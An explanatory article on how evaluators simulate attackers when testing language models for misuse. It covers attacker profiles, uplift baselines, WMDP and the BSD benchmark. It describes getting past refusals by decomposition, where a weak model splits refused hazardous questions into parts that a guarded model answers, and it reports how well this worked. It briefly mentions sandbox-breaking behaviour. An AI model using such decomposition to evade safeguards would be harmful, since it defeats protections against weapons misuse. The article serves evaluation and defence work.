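# Simulating realistic attackers in tests of language-model misuse

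## What a simulated attacker is and why evaluators build one

Before a company releases a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, its staff usually test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as developing a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Government institutes run similar tests. Neither can use real criminals, so they use a simulated attacker. This may be a sequence of requests written in advance, a second language model that writes requests as it goes along, or a person hired to play the part. The designers of the test have to decide what the attacker knows, what other tools it has and how long it keeps trying. The same model can get a worrying result or a reassuring one depending on these decisions.

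*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as using one or more models to advance an illegal or unethical task. The word "task" is important because the harms that worry evaluators most take many steps and often weeks of work, and a model may help a great deal with some steps while being useless for the rest.

### How a model answers and when it refuses

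A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually at random but with the more probable ones coming up more often, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If one word early in the answer has a probability of 70% and another 30%, about three runs in ten will pick the less likely word, and the rest of the answer will build on it. The same request can therefore produce a correct answer in one run, a mistaken answer in the next and a refusal in another.

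A model refuses when it declines to answer a request it judges harmful. Developers train models to refuse, and a capable model with such training or filtering is a guarded model. Many other models, usually weaker and free to download, answer harmful requests and are called unrestricted models. During development, a company may also keep a "helpful-only" version of its own model, which has no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do.

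Developers also use safeguards outside the model's own training. They limit who gets access, and they run classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block the hazardous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from another of its models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A tester who counts only blocks would miss any help in that answer.

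Two runs can also differ for another reason, which is that developers adjust safeguards after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly puts the same 542 expert-written biology prompts to leading models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one. All the refusals in the earlier run came from the model itself, but almost all in the later run were classifier blocks, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Claude Opus 5.5 became more permissive on harmless and borderline questions, answering 37.3% of them on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. An evaluator who runs a test only once cannot distinguish chance variation from a change in safeguards.

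### Why one harmful question tells so little

The simplest misuse test asks the model one openly harmful question and records whether it refuses. A refusal is reassuring about that question but much less so about a person who works for two weeks, because that person never has to ask it. Brown and colleagues cite a reported fraud in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked for cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do. Standard monitoring checks each conversation separately, so it has little to detect in such requests. The person can also rephrase a question the next day, check one answer against another and fill gaps from a textbook.

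Evaluators may learn just as little when the model answers the single question. Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker could solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests with internet searches and unrestricted models. If so, the attacker usually gains nothing new from the model's answer.

Adding even a few more messages to a test can change its results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares that model with its predecessor, Opus 5, on single requests and on longer conversations. On single requests, the newer model gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. Over several messages, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. These conversations are still much shorter than a project that runs for weeks.

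### Five choices, followed through one task

Suppose a task has six steps, all of which must be done correctly. The model under test always gets the first five right and gets the sixth right in one run in five. It answers questions about any single step but refuses a message that sets out the whole task. The evaluators will call the model dangerous if it raises the attacker's chance of finishing by at least ten percentage points.

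The evaluators simulate a novice who has a search engine but could never finish the task without the model. The novice asks the model about one step at a time, tries the task once, and gets credit only for finishing it. With the model's help, the novice finishes 20% of the time, so the evaluators judge the model "dangerous".

The gain also depends on the attacker profile, which describes the attacker's skills, knowledge, money, equipment, helpers and time. An attacker who does step six at work needs the model only for the other five steps and finishes every time, so the gain rises from 20 points to 100. A specialist who could do all six steps without the model gains nothing, so the same model looks harmless when tested with that profile.

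The baseline is what the attacker could achieve without the model under test, and uplift is the attacker's success with the model minus that baseline. If the novice has only a search engine, the baseline is zero. But the novice could also download a weaker, unrestricted model. Suppose that model handles the first five steps and completes the sixth 15% of the time. Uplift then drops to five percentage points and the verdict reverses, even though the novice's skill and the tested model's capability haven't changed.

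So far the novice has asked about one step at a time, which evaluators call decomposition. They call the smaller requests subtasks. If a simulated attacker pasted in the whole task, the model would refuse, the attacker would score zero, and the model would pass. The opposite error is also easy to make, because a real novice may not know that the task has six steps. Evaluators who write the six requests themselves give the attacker an expert's plan, and they should say so in the attacker's profile.

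A simulated attacker also has an attempt budget, the number of queries or complete tries it gets. With ten tries at step six, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. But an attacker who can't tell which of the ten answers is right has to pick one at random, and still has only a 20% chance. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money that an attacker can sustain. In this example, pass@5 is 67% and pass@100 is almost 100%.

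Scoring can change the result as much as any of these. If each correct step earns credit, the novice with one try averages 87%, even though the novice fails four times in five. A grader who cannot recognise a wrong sixth step would pass every try.

The choice of grader therefore matters. Large tests often use an autograder, a language model that receives an answer and a marking scheme and returns a score. It costs far less than an expert and can mark thousands of answers overnight. But its scores can vary between runs, and it may give a high score to a wrong answer that is fluently written, so careful evaluators have experts mark a sample by hand and check how often their scores agree with the autograder's.

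A failed simulated attack is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. A success shows that at least one route works under the test's conditions, but after a failure it is still possible that a better-informed or more patient attacker would have got through. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

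### Three kinds of test

Evaluators of misuse rely mainly on automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. Zhang points out that each method depends on its own assumptions about the attacker, which are often unstated.

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program gives to the model, scoring the results. A question-and-answer benchmark simulates an attacker who asks one well-formed question and accepts the reply without following up. When the benchmark instead has the model carry out a long task by itself, it simulates an attacker who assigns the task and does not intervene.

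In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. This simulates an attacker who has a specialist's knowledge and can spot a bad answer and press for a better one. The results depend heavily on which specialists take part and what resources they have.

A trial with human participants compares people who have access to the model with people who do not. The simulated attackers are the people the organisers could recruit, working with the time and resources the trial allows.

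One early trial illustrates the five choices. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) checked seven developers for such trials and listed only one, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. So the profile was a contractor with up to two days, the baseline was the internet without any other AI model, and the score measured a plan on paper. Because the safeguards were off, the trial measured how much Claude could help, but could not show how much of that help an ordinary user would get.

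Trials have since grown. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on a trial in which 527 participants without specialist knowledge wrote chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack plans, and 67 experts evaluated them.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

The easiest tests to run are sets of multiple-choice questions, which need an answer key but no grader. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes it as 4,157 expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions exclude sensitive and export-controlled material and instead cover the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, hence "proxy". The benchmark is also meant to measure unlearning, the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while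 leaving its other abilities intact.

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four openly downloadable models scored 78% to 86% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four options. Three of the four never refused a question. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions. WMDP is therefore almost useless for testing safeguards, because its questions rarely trigger them.

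In some versions of the test, the model cannot refuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a common method in which the software compares how probable the model makes each of the four options, without ever asking it to write an answer. The report notes that the score does not establish whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation, or whether it could use its knowledge in a task of several steps.

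A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have been told to guess. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) presents SciGuard, a safety system instructed to pick an option at random whenever a question might involve dangerous information, and counts the lower accuracy as a success. High scores don't reliably identify the strongest models either. When Brown and colleagues compared ten models, biology scores on WMDP had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with a general measure of ability in biology (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.94 for a harder set of questions they had built themselves. Ten models is a small sample, but the gap is wide. A WMDP score is some evidence of what a model has learned, but very weak evidence of what an attacker could complete with its help.

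### What hangs on the results

Zhang counts twelve developers that had published safety policies for their most capable models by April 2026. He describes the policies as nested if-then commitments: if tests show that a model's abilities cross a stated threshold, the developer applies stated safeguards or restricts the release. The policies vary widely in how clearly they describe the assumed attacker, and nobody has yet established how well developers keep such commitments under pressure.

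Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons assume an attacker. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. Anthropic continued this arrangement with the next version, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, states that Fable's safeguards are what allow the company to offer the model to all users. Test results can also lead to new protections before a wider release. After the 527-person trial, the developers of the tested model added safeguards in areas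 where the findings met or approached a threshold, most notably the radiological one.

Testing mistakes are more serious when a developer publishes the model itself for download. If evaluators made the simulated attacker too weak and missed a risk, nobody can recall the copies or add a filter to them later.

An unrealistic simulation can also make a test's result inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have become too easy to be informative and partly because the campaign's targets were also simulated.

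## Specifying the attacker's skills, knowledge, money and time

Uplift depends on both the model and the attacker. In the six-step example, the same model's uplift ranged from zero to 100 percentage points, depending on who used it. If one laboratory reports an uplift of 20 points and another reports 5 points for its own model, readers can't tell whether the models differ or only the attackers do, unless both laboratories describe the attackers.

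Zhang compares such results to changes measured from different baselines. He gives the example of agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Ratings from six large agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and researchers attributed 38% of the divergence to the agencies' choice of different attributes to rate.

Developers' safety policies also label similar levels of skill differently. Among the policies that Zhang collected, Anthropic's gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft's gives someone educated in those subjects as an example of a "medium-skilled" attacker.

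### Six attributes and the evidence for their tiers

To replace such labels, Zhang describes the attacker with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. A complete profile specifies one tier, or a range of tiers, for every attribute.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Basic: types requests into existing products. Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model. Advanced: builds software and workflows around models. Expert: alters a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Pioneer: redefines what is thought possible. |
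| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed. Aware: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. Educated: has some expertise and can plan. Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots the work alone. Authoritative: has intuitive mastery and innovates. |
| Organizational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who do everything. Group: 4 to 12 with an informal leader. Specialized: 12 to 30 with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100 under central command. Institutional: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members. |
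| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: restricted or institutional access. Dedicated: purpose-built and under the attacker's own control. Extensive: large, permanent facilities. |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000. $1,000 to $50,000. $50,000 to $1 million. $1 million to $10 million. Over $10 million. |
| Time horizon | Under a day. A day to a week. A week to a month. One to six months. Over six months. |

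The taxonomy is Zhang's capstone project for a master's degree in global affairs at Tsinghua University. He derived it from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and judged for himself that it met the criteria of the method he followed. The obvious test would be to have several evaluators code the same attacker, but the project does not include such a trial.

The financial tiers are among the best supported by evidence. A study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because so few cases reach it. Another weakness is that these figures show what attackers spent, while the attribute is meant to measure what they could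 have spent.

To set the attacker's time, Zhang uses planning periods from an American database of terrorism cases, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. A quarter of those plots took 20 days or less, and a quarter took 286 days or more. He also gives the interquartile range as 20 to 95 days, which doesn't match these quartiles; 95 days would be the median. For cyberattacks he uses "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a system before someone notices. The security firm Mandiant put the median at 14 days in 2025. But dwell time depends on the defenders' alertness as well as the attacker's patience, and it excludes preparation. Zhang treats both datasets as rough proxies.

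The organizational tiers build on Joshua Kilberg's classification of terrorist groups by leadership, specialised roles and central command, which he applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. For domain knowledge, Zhang draws on research into how people acquire skills and on studies of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and that nobody can fully write down. This matters for a test because a model that explains a procedure well may still be little help to someone who has never done it. The infrastructure tiers use cybersecurity analysts' distinction between equipment an attacker owns and equipment an intermediary owns and can withdraw.

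### Whether the attributes are independent and checkable

Zhang maintains that an attacker's tier on one attribute does not constrain the others. Since five attributes have five tiers and one has four, this allows 12,500 profiles, but many of them don't describe any real attacker. For example, an organisation with large permanent facilities has more than $1,000. Money also buys much of what the other attributes cover, including laboratory space, staff and people who can retrain a model, and Zhang notes that a longer time horizon lets an attacker accumulate knowledge. It is useful to ask about each attribute separately, but they aren't independent variables. If an evaluator raises the attacker's budget to $5 million and leaves everything else fixed, the simulation omits what the attacker would buy with the money.

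Some tiers are also much easier to check than others. Money, time and group size have numerical boundaries, although a cell of four people fits both of the lowest tiers. An auditor would not know what to look for when checking the criterion "redefines what is thought possible".

Three of the twelve codes in Zhang's two worked profiles don't match the definitions. One profile describes a graduate researcher in microbiology who has hardly used AI beyond consumer products. By the definitions this person is "basic", but Zhang codes them "intermediate", the tier for people who run their own models. The other profile describes a criminal group of five that rents its infrastructure. Zhang codes that infrastructure as "dedicated", the tier for attackers who own and control what they use. He also describes the group's fluency with AI as intermediate but codes it "advanced".

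These errors would change a test. An evaluator who followed the researcher's code would supply a privately run model that no company monitors, when the description calls for a chat window. If the taxonomy's author places a quarter of his codes too high, two laboratories are unlikely to agree without tighter definitions and some practice.

### How developers describe attackers

Zhang extracted every description of an attacker from the twelve developers' policies, covering cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. One of the most specific is in the AI developer Magic's 2024 policy. It describes a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

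Evaluators can use this description to recruit students of that level, give them three months and price the computing. But it doesn't specify whether the student has helpers or how large a "substantial" chance is, and $1 million falls exactly on the boundary between two of Zhang's financial tiers. Because Magic gave a figure, readers can also question how many undergraduates have $1 million, when nearly all of the forty European plots cost less than $50,000.

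The term "well-resourced" is too vague to dispute. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all use it, but it could mean a budget of $100,000 or $100 million. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes one set of safeguards as aimed mainly at attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", which is just as vague. The technology company G42 refers to "even a determined actor", which describes only the attacker's motivation.

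Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either domain, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for cyberattacks. Some of these policies discuss the harm in detail without specifying who would cause it. Zhang also notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of openly downloadable models have mostly published no attacker descriptions, even though anyone can retrain their models.

Vague descriptions of attackers also weaken promises about elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. Microsoft promises to extrapolate that effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's policy 75% for justifying its elicitation methods, but noted that it could explain what resources Microsoft assumes attackers have. The score seems generous, because an outsider who doesn't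 know those assumptions can't tell whether the evaluators did enough.

Anthropic has since changed some of the wording that Zhang surveyed in April 2026. He read version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. Zhang's quotation about "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" predates May 26, when Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. By September, Anthropic was explaining the threshold in terms of the scarce experts whom a model could replace. This describes the help an attacker lacks more clearly than it describes the attacker.

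For OpenAI, Zhang used version 2 of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Zhang's survey does not include OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law. That framework's middle tier for cyberattacks concerns "small organizations". For CBRN weapons, it defines "novice actors" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but does not define "an expert".

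The top cyber tier in that framework doesn't describe an attacker, because the model does the work without human intervention. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold, which uses a similar criterion. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, provided it has "the right tools and access". The attacker's skill therefore matters less at this level, but money and infrastructure still belong in the profile because someone has to supply those tools and pay for the computing.

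### Two scales from computer security

Evaluators could also borrow an existing scale. The research organisation RAND published one in 2024 for attackers who try to steal a model's weights. Its five tiers of operational capacity, as Zhang summarises them, are:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. organised cybercrime groups and insiders
4. routine operations by institutions with leading cyber skills
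5. the highest-priority operations of the very best of these institutions

RAND describes each tier by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. Tier two, for example, covers one person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Testers can therefore give a fairly full description of an attacker by citing a tier number, which is quick and makes it hard to leave out an attribute.

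RAND's scale fits many attackers poorly because their skills and resources are uneven. Zhang's microbiologist has months available, a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and no hacking skill. This person would look like an amateur on RAND's scale, but their training and laboratory would worry a biosecurity evaluator. Google DeepMind uses this unevenness in its own policy, arguing that the people who would gain the most CBRN help from a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing one at RAND's third tier.

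Another candidate is Structured Threat Information Expression, or STIX, a standard format in which governments and companies share information about cyberattackers. Its sophistication scale has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Zhang adapted this scale for his tiers of technical sophistication. Separate lists record the attacker's type, such as criminal or terrorist, and role, such as sponsor or malware author. A STIX level alone doesn't specify how many hours or dollars an evaluator should allow, and an "expert" at intrusion may know no chemistry.

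### Lone attackers, groups, insiders and states

A well-specified profile covers only one kind of attacker, and a model can help some kinds much more than others. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind. They argue that a lone attacker mostly gains information and troubleshooting, and is then limited by their own expertise and practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same answers because its members pool their skills and equipment.

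Insiders can get round the checks on identity, authorisation and use that stop other people, so a test of a guarded model through its public interface would underestimate what an insider could get from it. RAND's third tier groups insiders with crime syndicates, which may suit the study of theft but hides this difference in access.

States already have so much capability that their relative gain from a language model may be small. Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

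Averaging a model's effect across attackers hides how much the effect differs between them. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing a project from 0% to 2% for a lone novice, from 20% to 50% for a trained group and from 90% to 94% for a state. The average gain is 12 percentage points, which is far from the actual gain for any of the three. The average also weights them equally, although there are far more lone novices than states.

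Uplift may not rise or fall steadily with skill. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mainly gain speed and breadth. They infer this from a review of other studies and did not directly compare the four kinds of attacker. In one benchmark that used prewritten requests, changing the type of attacker barely changed the scores, so evaluators should measure differences between attacker types before relying on them.

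### Turning a profile into test settings

A harmless task shows how much a profile determines. Suppose the attacker wants to build a weather station that sends readings by radio from a mountain hut. The profile is the same as the microbiologist's, except that the field is electronics and the AI skill is corrected to "basic". The attacker is an engineering graduate who works alone, has used AI only through chat products, has access to a university workshop, has just under $1,000 and will spend four months on the project.

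In a trial with people, evaluators can set the attacker's background knowledge fairly easily by recruiting engineering graduates. For automated tests, Zhang suggests supplying completed versions of the subtasks that the attacker could do unaided, so that the model doesn't fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need its help. Somebody must decide which subtasks those are, and a wrong choice can hide some of the model's effect. For example, if the evaluators supply an antenna design that a real graduate would have got stuck on, the test misses any help the model would have given with it.

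For tools, "basic" means a chat window, with no privately run model and no custom software around it. But an engineering graduate could probably install a free program in an afternoon and use it to run a downloaded model. The tier alone isn't enough to decide whether to allow this, so the evaluators have to judge whether the attacker would think of doing it. They must also provide a workshop or state that they are testing only written plans.

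The four months are calendar time, so the evaluators have to guess the working hours. At ten hours a week, the graduate works for about 170 hours. At the same pace, the whole tier, from one month to six, covers about 40 to 260 hours. Few evaluators will pay for 170 hours per participant, but cutting the trial to 40 produces a less persistent attacker. Zhang also recommends allowing time for participants to get used to the test environment, because otherwise the score partly measures their unfamiliarity with it.

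Money and hours together determine how many attempts the graduate can make. At the April 2026 prices Zhang gives, a $100-a-month AI subscription costs $400 over the four months and leaves about $600. If the parts for one station cost $150, the graduate can build four. The $20 subscription leaves enough for six. At six minutes for each question and answer, 170 hours allows about 1,700 questions. The evaluators therefore need separate limits for questions and complete builds, and they have to choose the subscription themselves.

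Other profiles need a different kind of test. For an organised group, Zhang recommends several sessions with the work divided among participants. For attackers who can alter a model's weights, he recommends including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) in elicitation. The microbiologist already has much of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang would recruit people with expertise and test whether the model helps with planning and logistics. The criminal group knows less about its targets, so he would give more weight to factual questions.

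### Fixing the profile before the test

Evaluators have so much latitude in specifying the attacker that they have good reason to do it before anyone sees the scores. Suppose a model greatly helps graduates but hardly helps novices. A developer eager to release it could decide afterwards that novices had been the concern all along, without reporting a single inaccurate number.

Researchers in medicine and economics file pre-analysis plans for this reason. Selective reporting had distorted the published record, so they now commit to a method before they see the results. Zhang proposes a similar system for misuse tests. Developers would publish six-attribute profiles in their safety policies and explain with each new model how the tests matched them. An independent body would check that they had done both and keep a public registry that recorded each profile before the results were known and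 showed which tiers nobody had tested. Developers would withhold sensitive details.

The analogy with medicine is weaker than it looks, because investigators in a clinical trial choose the patients to whom the finding applies, whereas developers don't choose their attackers. A developer can register a profile, test against it honestly and still meet an attacker who doesn't fit it, perhaps a small group with little money and a borrowed laboratory. Registration also doesn't stop a developer from picking an easy profile in advance, and it might make that choice look more rigorous than it is. Attackers could also read a public registry to learn which kinds of attacker the tests left out.

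Zhang's scheme partly addresses this objection. Profiles can use ranges of tiers, and the registry would let regulators and rival laboratories see the gaps. Evaluators could also register several profiles and report any tests outside them under a separate label. OpenAI already treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real misuse, and it makes sense to treat results from a single profile with the same caution.

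An attacker can move up a tier without learning anything. Running a private model takes some skill today, but an AI agent that handles the installation would give a "basic" attacker the tools of an "intermediate" one. A registered profile therefore needs a date and a schedule for review. If the developer later finds that the simulated attacker was too weak, it should register a stronger one, run the test again, and keep the old result on record with its original profile.

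## Measuring what a model adds to what the attacker already has

An attacker profile fixes who the attacker is, but evaluators still have to measure the baseline, which they do by giving the same tasks to a simulated attacker who lacks the model under test. Brown and colleagues write uplift as the difference between two success rates:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, and $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share of those tasks that the attacker completes with a guarded model and a weaker, unrestricted model together. The share that the attacker completes with the unrestricted model alone is $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$.

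This formula does not include how the guarded model responds to an openly harmful question. An attacker who is refused still has the weak model, so a refusal leaves the attacker at the baseline rather than at zero. This baseline is stricter than in trials that give the control group only the internet. Uplift can be negative if misleading answers from the guarded model lead the attacker to drop a correct solution.

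In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the weak model is both a tool that an attacker could download and a stand-in for the attacker, since no person is involved. The researchers assume an attacker with "moderate domain expertise", but the simulated one has only the weak model's knowledge. They describe unrestricted models as cheap, imperfect substitutes for non-experts. The simulated baseline could be too low, because a real person would bring some knowledge of their own, or too high, because a person would be slower and less careful at combining a dozen technical answers.

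### How the BSD study selected its questions

Brown and colleagues posted *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* in 2025 and later retitled it *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Its question sets are called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). A stateful defence looks at a user's whole history of requests, but the questions can measure uplift without one.

Brown and colleagues needed new questions because the existing ones left little uplift to measure. Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, completes more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, so even a perfect guarded model could add less than ten points there. WMDP was also unsuitable because guarded models almost never refuse its questions. The researchers therefore set three criteria. Weak models should get the question wrong, guarded strong models should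 refuse it, and a strong model without safeguards should be able to answer it.

The researchers first had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions into more hazardous ones on the same topics, which produced 4,800 candidates. Several strong models then answered each candidate, and the researchers kept the 4,042 on which all of them agreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 1,227 of these. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, then attempted the refused questions, and the researchers kept the 50 that these models got wrong in at least four of five runs. An appendix to the study gives a different starting count of 7,500 candidates, generated in rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. These yielded 57 questions, from which the researchers removed seven near-duplicates. By that count, 0.7% of candidates made the final set, compared with 1% in the main text.

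The researchers also tried to build questions from hard mathematics problems and standard lists of harmful requests, but found none that were both difficult and refused. They produced only 15 cybersecurity questions, each worth almost seven percentage points, so most of the evidence comes from the biology set.

### What the simulated attacker gained

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B breaks each question into subquestions, a guarded model answers them, and Qwen2.5-7B uses the answers to choose one of four options. The attacker may call the guarded model up to twelve times per task, but all the calls feed a single final choice. Under pass@12, the attacker would instead make twelve attempts at the task and succeed if any one of them were right.

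GPT-5 gave the correct option only 1.3% of the time when asked the whole question directly, because it nearly always refused. With decomposition, the attacker got the correct option 45.3% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3.0% and 41.6%. The guarded models' refusals therefore gave much less protection than a test with direct questions would suggest.

GPT-5's uplift is smaller than the 44-point jump from 1.3% to 45.3%, because the formula subtracts what the weak model achieves alone. Brown and colleagues describe that baseline as close to random guessing, which is 25% with four options. They also report a more precise control, in which Qwen2.5-7B answered its own subquestions without help and scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on how many it wrote. Against that range, GPT-5's uplift is about 12 to 18 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 8 to 14. Comparing only the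 direct and decomposed scores would overestimate GPT-5's contribution by a factor of two or three.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse. Brown and colleagues found smaller gains on the cybersecurity questions, which they attribute partly to the guarded models refusing fewer of them. Fewer refusals narrow the gap between asking directly and asking in parts, but they don't lower uplift as the formula defines it, because the weak model's score doesn't depend on how often the guarded model refuses.

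Two further experiments help to locate the source of the gain. In one, with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the guarded one, success rose as the attacker used more subtasks. The Qwen2.5-7B control showed no clear trend on its fifty questions. Its score rose from 27.6% with three subquestions to 33.2% with nine, then fell to 30.4% with twelve. This suggests that the gain with Mixtral-8x22B and GPT-4.1 did not come simply from spending longer on each question.

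The other experiment used ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answers when asked. Decomposition lowered the score because the strong model never saw the whole question and the weak model had to do the last piece of reasoning. Decomposition helps an attacker only when it gets answers that the strong model would otherwise withhold. Evaluators who split every task by default will therefore understate the help available from a model that would have done the whole task when asked.

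### How the design shapes the uplift figure

The last filter has the largest effect on the result. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models failed, which guaranteed a low baseline and left as much room as possible for a guarded model to help. The filter removed 96% of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. Lucky guesses can't explain so many removals. A model guessing blindly among four options would get at least four of five attempts wrong on 63% of questions, and two such models would both do so on about 40%. Only 4% survived, so the weak models could evidently answer most of what Claude refused.

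The uplift figure therefore describes a rare kind of question, and the attacker's gain on the other 1,177 refused questions could be much smaller. This selection is a problem if evaluators want to know how much a model helps across a whole project, because it exaggerates that help. But in the six-step task described at the beginning, the attacker's success depended entirely on the one hard step. If BSD's questions resemble that step, selecting for them makes sense, since an average over easy questions would hide the danger.

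BSD's answer key may also contain errors, because it treats an answer as correct when several strong models agree, and strong models can share a mistake. Even a few errors could matter, because the last filter keeps questions that the weak models get wrong according to the key. Suppose the key was wrong for 1% of the 1,227 refused questions, or about twelve, and the weak models knew the true answers. The filter would mark their answers wrong and keep all twelve questions, which would make up almost a quarter of the final fifty. A strong model that made the same mistakes as the models behind the key would get credit for wrong answers, and the measured uplift would be too high.

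BSD scores rise closely with general ability in biology, which is some evidence against this worry. But a stronger model is also more likely to agree with a panel of strong models, whether or not the panel is right, so the correlation doesn't settle the matter. A few specialists could settle it by checking fifty questions. The agreement filter also discarded questions on which the panel disagreed, and an attacker would presumably get less reliable help with those.

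A multiple-choice test can understate or overstate the gain from a model. Suppose an attacker knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. The score is then $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 45.3% implies real knowledge of about 27% of the questions, and a score of 30% implies about 7%. Guessing therefore shrinks a 20-point difference in knowledge to a 15-point difference in scores, which hides a quarter of the gain. On the other hand, the test gives the attacker four candidate answers, one of them correct, while someone working on a real project would have to come up with the answer and recognise it as right.

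Direct scores can fall below chance because the researchers count a refusal as a wrong answer, even though an attacker who is refused can still guess. GPT-5 scored 1.3%, while random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

Fifty questions also leave a wide margin of error. If the researchers had drawn a different fifty of the same kind, a score near 45% would typically have moved by about seven points. They ran the attacks up to five times, which averages out some of the randomness in the models' answers but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. An uplift of 12 to 18 points is large enough to take seriously, but the results for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by less than four points, which is too little to rank one above the other.

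### Measuring a change in belief

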